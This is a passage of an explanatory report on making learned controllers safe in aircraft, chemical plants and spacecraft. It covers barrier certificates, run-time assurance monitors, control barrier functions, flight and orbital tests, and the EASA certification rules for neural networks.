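If B starts at or below zero, the third condition keeps it there, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. Suppose the tank's controller removes a fifth of the temperature error e in every cycle, the tank starts within 10 °C of its target, and errors above 15 °C are unsafe. Then B = |e| − 10 is a barrier certificate with λ = 0.8, because its value after one cycle, 0.8|e| − 10, is always less than 0.8(|e| − 10).

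For a more complicated system, researchers often train a second network to serve as B and then have to prove that it meets the conditions for every state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) point out in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that the work grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 100 grid points for each quantity, two quantities need 10,000 checks and six need a trillion. The paper proposes checking the certificate during operation instead, and only for the states that the system could reach in the next few moments, which makes the check a kind of run-time monitor.

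A certificate also becomes invalid if a new obstacle appears. Lv and colleagues repair it in a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere else. They first adjust only the last layer of the certificate's network, which is a fast linear calculation. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well, and as a last resort they retrain both inside the box. They also have to prove that the system stays safe when it crosses the edge of the box.

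They tested this on four small control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, and added five obstacles to each. The repair succeeded every time, while retraining from scratch mostly failed to finish within two hours. The repaired controllers scored 16% lower on average at their original tasks. Each repaired controller comes with a new proof, unlike a network that keeps learning in service. The proof still relies on an accurate model of the system and on sensors that detect the obstacle. For the pendulum, the first repair took more than 15 minutes and later ones about a minute and a half. A mining vehicle could stop and wait that long, but an aircraft in flight could not.

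## Can a simple safety monitor make a learned controller acceptable?

Engineers may not need to prove that a learned controller is safe if something else can reliably stop it from doing harm. In run-time assurance, a simple, fully verified monitor checks the vehicle or plant while the learned controller runs it, and switches to a conventional backup before the situation becomes dangerous. Similarly, the chemical tank had a separate safety system that closed the steam valve at 95 °C. A moving vehicle is harder to protect because the point at which it is in danger depends on its speed and surroundings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the method particularly where complete verification is infeasible.

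### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture of 1998, whose co-inventor Lui Sha later described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". It has four parts:

| Part | Job | Must be fully verified? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex controller | Runs the system in normal conditions | No |
| Monitor | Detects that the system is getting too close to danger | Yes |
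| Recovery controller | Brings the system to a safe state, or keeps it in one | Yes |
| Switch | Determines which controller's commands reach the actuators | Yes |

The complex controller can also be conventional rather than learned. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a sophisticated controller alongside a simpler one, which is based on the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

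ASTM, a standards organization, published a version of this architecture for drones as standard F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It requires the monitor, switch and recovery controller to have the assurance level that the complex controller's job would normally require. If losing control would be catastrophic, all three need DAL A. The designers assume that the complex controller could issue any command at any time, so only the other three parts can keep a bad command from causing an accident. The recovery controller may perform less well, but it has to work wherever the complex controller operates.

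The verified parts also have to keep running when the network's computer fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design doesn't protect against a crash of a shared operating system, which could also stop the recovery controller.

Run-time assurance can greatly reduce what engineers have to show about the network. Suppose an accident must happen less than once in a billion hours, and the three verified parts together fail once in every million times they are needed. The system then meets the requirement if they are needed less than once in 1,000 hours. Testers can demonstrate that with about 3,000 hours of operation in which the verified parts are never needed, instead of three billion hours without an accident.

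The one-in-a-million figure would have to be justified mostly by reviewing the simple parts and proving them correct. It is a hundred times lower than one in 10,000, the IAEA's threshold for caution. If the figure were set at that threshold instead, the network could need the monitor to intervene no more than once in 100,000 hours, and the test would take 300,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that whatever causes the network to fail doesn't affect the monitor.

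Retraining is also easier, because the three verified parts stay the same. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lists as a benefit that the complex controller can be upgraded quickly with few changes to the approval.

### A switching rule

Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle towards an obstacle at speed v, and the recovery controller simply brakes with deceleration a. If braking starts t seconds after the monitor's reading, the vehicle first travels vt at full speed and then v²/(2a) while braking. The monitor must therefore act when the distance to the obstacle falls to

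d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, this is 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

Part of the delay comes from the monitor. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor that takes readings at fixed intervals, and needs up to one interval to compute, must look two intervals further ahead than the recovery requires. With readings every quarter of a second, that accounts for the whole half-second. A more complex monitor that needs twice as long would have to act at 60 metres.

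Other uncertainties enlarge the margin too:

| What the monitor allows for | Distance at which it acts |
|---|---|
| Exact readings and a 0.5 s delay | 50 m |
| Distance reading up to 2 m too long | 52 m |
| Network accelerating at 2 m/s² during the delay | 54.4 m |
| Speed reading up to 1 m/s too low | 54.6 m |
| Delay of 1 s | 60 m |
| All four problems together | 76.9 m |

Suppose the network would have started braking at 58 metres, at a gentle 4 m/s². The vehicle would have stopped after 50 metres, with 8 to spare. A monitor that acts at 50 metres would have stayed inactive as the vehicle slowed. A monitor that allows for all four problems brakes hard 19 metres before the network would have started, although the network's own braking would have been enough.

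For an aircraft, engineers usually can't write the safe region as a short formula. The monitor can instead simulate the recovery manoeuvre every cycle, starting from where the aircraft would be after the network's next command. It lets the command through only if the simulated path avoids every hazard and ends in a safe state, such as circling at constant altitude. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that this also works better in changing surroundings, but that the prediction is less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

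### Correcting commands instead of switching

A switch gives the network either full control or none. A control barrier function instead limits each command by just as much as safety requires. It is a function h of the system's state that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, the opposite sign from the barrier certificates of the previous section. A command is acceptable if

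rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left, so it never falls below zero.

For the vehicle, ignoring delays, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, or d − v²/10. If u is the acceleration, h changes at a rate of −v − vu/5, and the condition becomes

u ≤ −5 + 5γh/v

With γ = 0.5 per second, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s has these limits:

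| Distance | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Result if the network wants to hold its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | +2.5 m/s² | No change |
| 80 m | 40 | 0 | No change |
| 60 m | 20 | −2.5 m/s² | Moderate braking |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | Full braking |

With several commands, such as steering and acceleration, a small optimization program finds the acceptable combination closest to what the network asked for.

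A switch with no delay would do nothing until 40 metres and then brake fully. The barrier function starts correcting just inside 80 metres, so it brakes more gently but interferes earlier. Raising γ to 1 postpones the first correction to 60 metres and makes the braking build up faster. Hobbs and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated both methods on a similar problem.

Barrier functions also take more work to design and compute. In every safe state, the actuators must be able to carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition. Full braking always satisfies it here, but finding a suitable h for a complicated vehicle is the main difficulty of the method.

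### Flight tests

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that learned during flight to compensate for simulated failures, such as a jammed tail surface. The aircraft kept its conventional control system, and the pilot could switch back to it.

The safety monitor with the best operational record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. It entered service on American F-16s in 2014. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g).

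Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 rescue in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground.

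The designers worked hard to avoid needless interventions, ranking doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot warned that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in one series of flight tests the system carried out about 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours.

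Learned agents have flown the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 test flights in December 2022, in which agents manoeuvred against simulated opponents. In September 2023, an agent fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

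A much older system constrained these agents. The Air Current describes "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. Because this protection didn't depend on the agents, one team could change its agents and fly them again within hours. Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

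Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their own switch during the dogfights. The automatic trips may still have acted, and the flights were far too few to establish a low failure rate. If each of the 21 flights had lasted two hours, a perfect record would support only a claim of less than one failure in 14 hours. The flights are better evidence that engineers can test unproven agents safely than that the agents are safe.

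Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a method based on barrier functions on the same aircraft in September 2024. It blends two commands instead of searching for the smallest correction:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ rises towards 1 as the safety margin shrinks. The backup was usually a level turn away from the boundary. In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but it exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than they did in the model. The system also intervened fairly far from the altitude floor. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied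 barrier functions to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. Such agents depend on a sensor to find the target, and a monitor that checks only altitude or g-force limits can't detect that an agent has misjudged the target's position.

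### Dangers that the monitor can't measure

The braking rule works only if the monitor has the correct distance to the obstacle. Suppose a network finds pedestrians in camera images and sends their distances to both the learned controller and the monitor. If the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor calculates as if the road were empty and does not brake, even if its code has no errors. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an American research workshop, identifies this lack of "ground truth at run-time" as the limitation of monitoring.

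F3269 requires an input manager to check unverified data before the monitor uses them. Such a check could reject a distance that jumps from 80 metres to 20 in a tenth of a second, but it couldn't add a pedestrian who never appeared in the data.

The usual remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors. A laser scanner can measure the distance to a solid object without recognizing what it is. If the camera network misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the scanner misses one in 1,000, both miss one in ten million if their failures are independent. But if 1% of the camera's misses happen in fog that also blinds the scanner, both miss about 11 in ten million.

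Independent sensors can't cover every danger. Satellite navigation and a map of runways can show that a camera has guided an aircraft to the wrong place, but not that a truck is on the runway. Unless traffic lights transmit their state by radio, a monitor that checks for red lights has to recognize them, which is the same task that required a neural network. The monitor is then no simpler to verify than the system it supervises.

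### Situations without a safe fallback

An aircraft can't stop as a fallback, and even a good recovery manoeuvre can be harmful at the wrong time. Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly, so the pilot has to fly without its protection in those conditions.

F3269 deals with this by allowing the complex controller to operate only in conditions for which designers provide a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery controller that can keep the system safe. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German design for a cargo drone whose safety system ends the flight if the drone crosses the boundary of its permitted area, before it can reach a populated one. This fallback is acceptable only because the drone is restricted to flying over unpopulated areas.

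*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes similar restrictions for a planned test of a network that flies one aircraft in formation with another. The network would have control only inside the test range, in scenarios the team had planned and simulated beforehand, and with enough space for a safety pilot to recover the aircraft.

If no fallback stays available indefinitely, the monitor can use one that must begin by a deadline. Suppose a drone leaves its landing site with enough battery for ten minutes of flight and must keep one minute in reserve. After x minutes it has 10 − x left and needs x + 1 to return safely, so it must turn back within 4.5 minutes. If it comes within reach of another landing site before then, the monitor can approve a new plan with a later deadline. The drone may continue only while it has an approved plan it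 can still carry out.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to avoid verifying the recovery controller in advance. The recovery controller proposes a plan in every cycle, and a verified program checks it. If the new plan fails, the system carries out the last one that passed. In a case study, neural networks proposed the plans for groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture still prevented collisions. This design departs from F3269's requirement for a fully assured recovery controller, and it makes safety depend more on the checking program and the accuracy of its model of the aircraft.

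Separate fallbacks can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, a system that handles the most urgent danger first may pull up and cross the boundary. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a system costs much more and takes longer to develop.

### Switching too often

If the braking monitor returns control as soon as the vehicle is back within its limits, the network accelerates, the monitor brakes again, and the vehicle may jerk back and forth several times a second. Engineers call this chattering. It wears out actuators and can make passengers uncomfortable.

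Chattering can even make a vehicle unstable when both controllers are stable on their own. Take an invented aircraft with two deviations, x and y, from its intended path:

- In each cycle, the first controller changes x to 0.5x + 2y and y to 0.5y.
- The second changes x to 0.5x and y to 2x + 0.5y.

Either controller alone eventually brings both deviations to zero. But if the aircraft starts with x = 1 and y = 0 and the second controller acts first, alternating between them gives:

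| Cycle | Controller | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Second | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | First | 4.25 | 1 |
| 3 | Second | 2.1 | 9 |
| 4 | First | 19.1 | 4.5 |

Each controller enlarges the deviation that the other was reducing, so verifying them separately isn't enough if the system can switch between them quickly.

Blending the commands avoids sudden switches but doesn't always prevent oscillation. When the X-62A's pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as the weight λ rose and fell. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the oscillation by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority there.

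Designers can also make the recovery controller keep control until the system is well clear of danger. The braking monitor might act at 50 metres but release the vehicle only when it has 20 metres more than it needs to stop. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path clears the terrain. The disadvantage is that needless interventions also last longer.

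## How have learned controllers been used in chemical plants and spacecraft?

Since January 2022, a learned controller has operated two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Space engineers have tried learned components more briefly, on a small satellite, on a robot inside the International Space Station and in planning two drives of a Mars rover. The projects differ in how directly the learned component controls the hardware. The valves and the satellite follow its commands directly, within limits. The robot uses its output as a first guess for a conventional solver, and engineers checked the rover's plan before sending it.

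### A distillation column in Japan

The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid level has to stay steady, and the column should be heated with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Weather and changes in the raw material disturb both. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes because conventional controllers had not solved the problem.

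The chemical company JSR, which then owned the plant, used a program trained by reinforcement learning for this job. The control-systems maker Yokogawa had developed the method with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The program sets the two valve openings itself, and the rest of the plant keeps its ordinary controls. JSR sold its synthetic-rubber business to the ENEOS group in April 2022, and the plant now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

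Engineers trained the learned controller on a simulator of the plant. According to Yokogawa's joint announcement with JSR (2022), they then checked it against live data and past operating data, including how it would have responded when problems occurred. For six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. If the engineers found its behaviour hard to explain, they trained it again.

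Fixed rules limit what the program can command. The plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in place, and operators can switch the program off and return to normal control.

The first trial of direct control ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no substandard product. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after nearly a year of operation in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa (2023) jointly reported that the controller used 40% less steam than operators had used to hold the level by hand. In 2026, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the controller had worked for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

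All these figures come from the plant's owners and Yokogawa, which also sponsored Control Global's article. If one unchanged model had run for the full four years, or about 35,000 hours, without a failure, the formula for failure-free testing would support a claim of less than one failure in about 12,000 hours, or 16 months. That would be useful for a controller backed by a shutdown system, but it would not justify replacing the shutdown system.

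The model changed at least once. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version that started in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, and says plant staff were working on another. The 2023 announcement, however, presents it as a strength that the same model stayed in use after modifications during a shutdown. That may have been a later shutdown, but anyone estimating a failure rate would need to know which version ran when.

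The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, so its results are fairly predictable, but its individual moves are not. During the 35 days, operators phoned one of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since become comfortable with it, and staff say they learn from its moves.

ENEOS Materials does not leave safety to the program. Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". People choose the target level, watch the column and decide when to stop the program or replace the model. Sakura advises against using such controllers where conventional ones already work well. Yokogawa has sold the method as a service since February 2023. The Yokkaichi staff would like to try it on the downstream polymerization process, which they expect to be difficult.

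### A satellite's reaction wheels

An operator has time to step in when controlling a distillation column, which changes slowly, but nobody can step in on a satellite that is out of radio contact. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested a neural network that controlled the orientation of InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite built by universities in Würzburg and Berlin. An earlier European project designed a learned component to correct a satellite's conventional controller, but the component never got full control of the satellite in orbit.

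InnoCube turns using three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite rotates in the other. Once per second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the satellite's rotation and the wheel speeds, and commands a torque for each wheel. Its inputs cover the present and the previous second, so it can estimate how the satellite is moving without an internal memory. The researchers trained it entirely in simulation, where they varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% on each axis and added sensor noise. They then uploaded it with its weights fixed.

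A set of conventional rules called the Safety Cage surrounds it. The software cuts off any command that exceeds the limits on torque and wheel speed. The limit on wheel speed is useful because it restricts the satellite's rotation whatever the network commands. If the satellite and a wheel both start at rest,

satellite's rotation = wheel speed × (wheel's inertia / satellite's inertia)

With the published values, this gives:

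| Axis of rotation | Wheel-speed limit | Satellite's rotation at the limit | Rotation at the wheel's top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either short axis | 1,500 rpm | 12° per second | 130° per second |
| Long axis | 700 rpm | 24° per second | 570° per second |

Rotating faster than 20° per second could strain InnoCube's antennas, and the wheel limit alone doesn't prevent this on the long axis. A separate monitor therefore switches the controller off if the satellite exceeds that rate on any axis. The satellite then drifts without commands, which is safe for InnoCube because it has solar panels on every long side and generates enough power while tumbling. A spacecraft that has to point its panels at the Sun in safe mode would need a second, trusted attitude controller.

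The first test took place on 30 October 2025, while the satellite was passing over its ground station. The network brought it to within 1° of the target on all axes in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining four and a half minutes of the recording. The researchers then trained the network further, with the new safety limits included in the simulation. In December, they ran it unsupervised for up to 15 minutes at a time and compared it with the satellite's conventional controller:

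| Test | Learned controller got within 1° | Conventional controller got within 1° |
|---|---|---|
| The same turn, repeated | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| A list of different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

This doesn't show that learned controllers point more accurately in general. The conventional controller's strictest requirement was ±17°, and nobody had retuned it after launch. The angles also come only from the satellite's gyroscopes, so the tests could not reveal gyroscope errors.

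The results are more informative about how the network performs with faulty hardware. Wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to start, failed to respond to commands at low speed or gave false readings of sudden jumps in speed. The simulation included none of these faults. The repeated turns took between 44 and 96 seconds in orbit, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation, but the network completed all of them. The manoeuvres described in the paper add up to less than an hour, which is far too short to establish a failure rate.

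The Safety Cage never had to intervene, so the flights did not test it either. Its main limits do not depend on the target, so a network that turned the satellite slowly and smoothly in the wrong direction would stay within them.

One pass through the network takes about 38 milliseconds, or 4% of the one-second cycle. This measured time is not a proven worst-case execution time, but the margin is very large. Replaying a flight would be harder than expected for such a small network, because the published telemetry has one sample every two seconds and so omits half of the controller's cycles.

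Djebko and colleagues call for more research on formal verification to complement the Safety Cage. Their neural-network units use a smooth curve instead of max(0, …), so a solver can't split each unit into two exactly linear cases, as it could with the collision-avoidance networks.

Operators still set the limits, and only they can reset the system after a shutdown. They also keep the 15-minute cap for safety and power reasons. Small disturbances gradually add momentum to the wheels. A satellite can shed this momentum by using magnetic coils to push against the Earth's magnetic field. The next step is to let the network manage this process too, which takes longer than the current tests last.

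### Starting guesses for a space-station robot

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, 30 cm wide, that flies inside the International Space Station by blowing air. It can plan a flight with an optimization solver, GuSTO, which looks for the path that needs the least thruster effort within limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles. GuSTO starts from a guessed path, usually a straight line. It replaces the difficult constraints with simpler ones that are accurate near that path, solves the simplified problem, and repeats the process from the new path.

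In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) trained a network to supply a better starting guess. The network takes 20 numbers describing the start, the goal and the obstacle, and outputs 76 coefficients describing a whole path. They trained it on about 13,000 paths that GuSTO had found in simulation.

The network's guess never reaches the thrusters directly. A much simpler problem, x² = 4, shows what this achieves. Newton's method repeatedly replaces x with the average of x and 4/x. Suppose it stops when x² is within 0.01 of 4:

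| First guess | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.00001 |
| 100 | 8 | 2.0001 |
| −3 | 3 | −2.00001 |
| 0 | – | None, because 4/0 is undefined |

A bad guess can slow the solver down or keep it from finding an answer, but the stopping test rejects wrong answers. If a problem has two right answers, the guess can also determine which one the solver finds.

The test on the space station took place on 13 February 2025, in a session with four hours of autonomous operation. Astrobee flew 18 trajectories, starting the solver both from a straight line and from the network's guess. The obstacles were virtual. On average, the solver needed:

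| Type of flight | From a straight line | From the network's guess |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation or obstacles | 2,096 iterations (8.3 s) | 2,357 iterations (8.9 s) |
| With rotation | 634 iterations (2.6 s) | 254 iterations (1.1 s) |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 iterations (14.3 s) | 2,106 iterations (7.0 s) |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 iterations (11.2 s) | 3,065 iterations (12.7 s) |

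The network cut the solver's work by more than half for flights with rotation and by half for flights around familiar obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, it mostly proposed paths that broke the constraints, for example by sending the robot straight into the obstacle. The solver repaired these paths, which took about a second and a half.

Banerjee and colleagues write that both guesses led to the same final path in all cases, but their averages don't quite fit this. Paths that started from the network's guess took on average 32% less effort with familiar obstacles and 12% more with unfamiliar ones. GuSTO finds a path that is better than its neighbours but not necessarily the best overall, so the network's guess probably led some flights around a different side of the obstacle, much as a guess of −3 leads to −2.

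The solver also makes timing harder. The number of iterations it could complete in time varied with the load on Astrobee's processor. The team had to adjust the iteration limits, the required precision and the spacing of points along the path to make planning reliable.

People on the ground chose every start, goal and virtual obstacle, and stood ready to fly the robot by remote control. The robot sometimes lost track of its position in parts of the module with few visual landmarks, so the team also programmed it to abort. A solver could not have prevented these errors, because it plans from whatever position it receives.

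### Two drives on Mars

Radio delay makes it impossible to steer a Mars rover from Earth. Human planners instead study the terrain and send a list of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. A generative model chose the waypoints for two drives of the Perseverance rover, on 8 and 10 December 2025, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) by JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover.

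The model, Anthropic's Claude, used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulders and sand ripples, and drew a continuous path between them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticized and revised its drafts, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

Before sending the commands, JPL ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Engineers reviewed the route and made minor changes. Where it passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, they specified it more precisely, because ground-level images that the model had not been given showed the ripples more clearly. Sand is a serious hazard to rovers, and an earlier one, Spirit, got permanently stuck in it in 2009. On Mars, Perseverance's navigation program, AutoNav, steered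 around obstacles between the waypoints as usual.

The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, which took two and a half hours. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time. The drives show that the model can produce a usable route, but two successes after human corrections can't show that its routes are as safe as a planner's. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported in August 2026 that AutoNav was handling nearly all of the rover's driving and that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes.

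JPL itself decided whether to send the commands. If a plan had failed the simulation or worried a reviewer, the rover could have stayed where it was for another day.

### Comparing the arrangements

Each arrangement preserves different kinds of determinism:

| Where the learned component stands | Repeatable output | Bounded response time | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the loop (column, satellite) | Yes, if the model is frozen and its arithmetic is fixed | Easy to achieve, because a plain network does the same work every cycle | Engineers know the limits on its commands, but not the commands |
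| Before a solver (Astrobee) | Yes, if the solver stops after a set number of iterations, not when time runs out | Only with a cap, which may leave the robot without a plan | Engineers know that a finished path meets the constraints, but not which path it will be |
| Before a human and simulated check (Perseverance) | Not needed from the model, because the approved plan is a stored file | Not needed from the model, because it works on the ground | Engineers can read and rehearse the whole plan before use |

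The Mars arrangement places the fewest requirements on the model. If the model proposed a different route each time, JPL could choose one and discard the others. The simulator and the rover would still receive the same file, bit for bit, and the rover would run it with its conventional software. The rover's movements on Mars are less certain, because AutoNav reacts to rocks that the planners may not have seen.

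None of the arrangements needs the network's output to be bitwise identical on different hardware. The satellite corrects small errors in its next cycle, and Astrobee's solver removes most of the difference between two similar guesses. But if an obstacle lies directly in the robot's path, a rounding difference in the guess could decide whether the robot passes on the left or the right. An engineer who rehearses the flight on another processor could then see a different path from the one the robot takes, although both are safe.

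Each check also covers only what it represents. InnoCube's main limits don't include its target, Astrobee's solver accounts only for the obstacles it has been given, and a rover simulation tests driving only on the simulated ground. In the sand-ripple case, people made the correction after comparing the route with additional pictures.

How much checking is possible depends mainly on how soon the system has to act. JPL could wait until its engineers were satisfied, and Astrobee could hover for ten seconds while its solver worked. InnoCube needed a new command every second, which left time only for simple limits. At the Yokkaichi plant, valve movements were 15 minutes apart, so operators had time to approve each one. They did so for six months before letting the program act alone. Continuing to approve each movement would have made it easier to justify, but it would also have kept the operators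 working on the valves, and one of the project's goals was to relieve them of that work.

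## What do aviation and plant-safety regulators accept today?

Aviation and nuclear regulators don't ban neural networks, but they limit the harm a failure can cause. European aviation guidance goes no higher than DAL C, the level for failures classed as major. The FAA has agreed on a way to certify one network with a DAL D function. Under the rules for process plants and reactors, a learned component is easiest to use outside the protection system.

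### Learning assurance

Under DO-178C, developers trace each line of code to a requirement, but nobody can do this for the individual weights of a neural network. EASA therefore proposes "learning assurance" in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. This requires developers to show that they found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new inputs and under disturbances. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can use it to set conditions for individual projects.

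Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For a network that finds runways, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Engineers define the operational design domain, including the distances, weather, brightness and camera blur that the network must handle.
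2. They collect and label images that cover this domain, and keep the training, validation and test images independent of each other.
3. They train candidate networks and use the validation images to choose one.
4. They try the chosen network on the test images, on cases at the edges of the domain, and on inputs designed to mislead it.
5. They freeze the network and convert it for the aircraft's computer.
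6. They repeat the tests on the converted network, then test the whole system with its camera against the original requirements.

If the fourth step reveals a weakness and the developers retrain, they may need new test images, because the old ones have influenced the design.

EASA also wants evidence that training is reproducible, though repeated runs need not produce identical weights. Developers have to study how much the result changes with different training examples, wrong labels or different random starting weights. If engineers train the tank network ten times, for example, they can compare the valve commands for one state of the tank. Commands between 37% and 41% would mean the training process is fairly stable, while a range of 20% to 58% would mean the network's behaviour depends largely on chance differences between training runs.

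Developers must also state a generalisation bound. Because such bounds are often too loose for large networks, EASA also allows bounds calculated from a large, separate test set. It considers mathematical proof promising but so far limited to small regions of the input space.

### From the trained model to the installed one

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA separates training from inference. Developers can train a network on the ground with almost any software, and regulators focus on the frozen model that flies. Developers who want credit for the training software must qualify it. If a developer later changes the aircraft's hardware or the software that runs the model, they must analyse which parts of the approval still hold.

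The installed model doesn't have to match the trained one bit for bit. Developers set a tolerance in advance, then check that the conversion preserves the model's performance and other important properties. If the trained tank network commands 39.0% and the installed version commands 39.2%, a tolerance of half a percentage point would allow the difference. If a program compares the output with a limit, developers would also need to check the resulting decisions.

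Developers also have to set requirements for the model's worst-case execution time, and the usual rules for aviation software and multicore processors apply. EASA has no equivalent rules for GPUs yet, and mentions their complex interference and "non-deterministic pipelining". It also warns about "sponge examples", inputs that an attacker designs to make a model compute longer. These could slow down an early-exit network but would have little effect on a plain feed-forward one.

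### The limit at DAL C

EASA will initially refuse learned components at DAL A or B because the industry has little operational experience with the agency's guidance, and nobody has yet established how to meet some of the harder objectives at those levels. For unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in data without being given the right answers, EASA accepts only DAL D.

The time needed for failure-free testing suggests a similar boundary, although EASA doesn't justify its limit this way. Demonstrating the DAL C rate takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or four months with 100 copies running day and night. The same 100 copies would need 34 years to demonstrate the DAL B rate. Testing conventional software for that long is just as impractical, but reviewers can read its design.

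A safety monitor doesn't always lower the assurance level a neural network needs. ASTM F3269 requires no particular level for the network if the monitor, switch and recovery controller are good enough, but EASA's concept paper allows no reduction for items within the learned part. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that a network's assurance level can't be lowered on the grounds that the network is only one part of a larger system. EASA does accept monitors and conventional backups as a remedy when developers can't fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or for explaining the network's outputs, but not as a replacement for the safety assessment.

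### European rules in preparation

EASA is turning this guidance into regulation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and covers systems that assist people or work with them under their supervision. It would require developers to train models offline and introduce every update through a documented change process. EASA told the trade publication Halldale that it does not permit learning during operation "at this stage" (*Navigating the Runway*).

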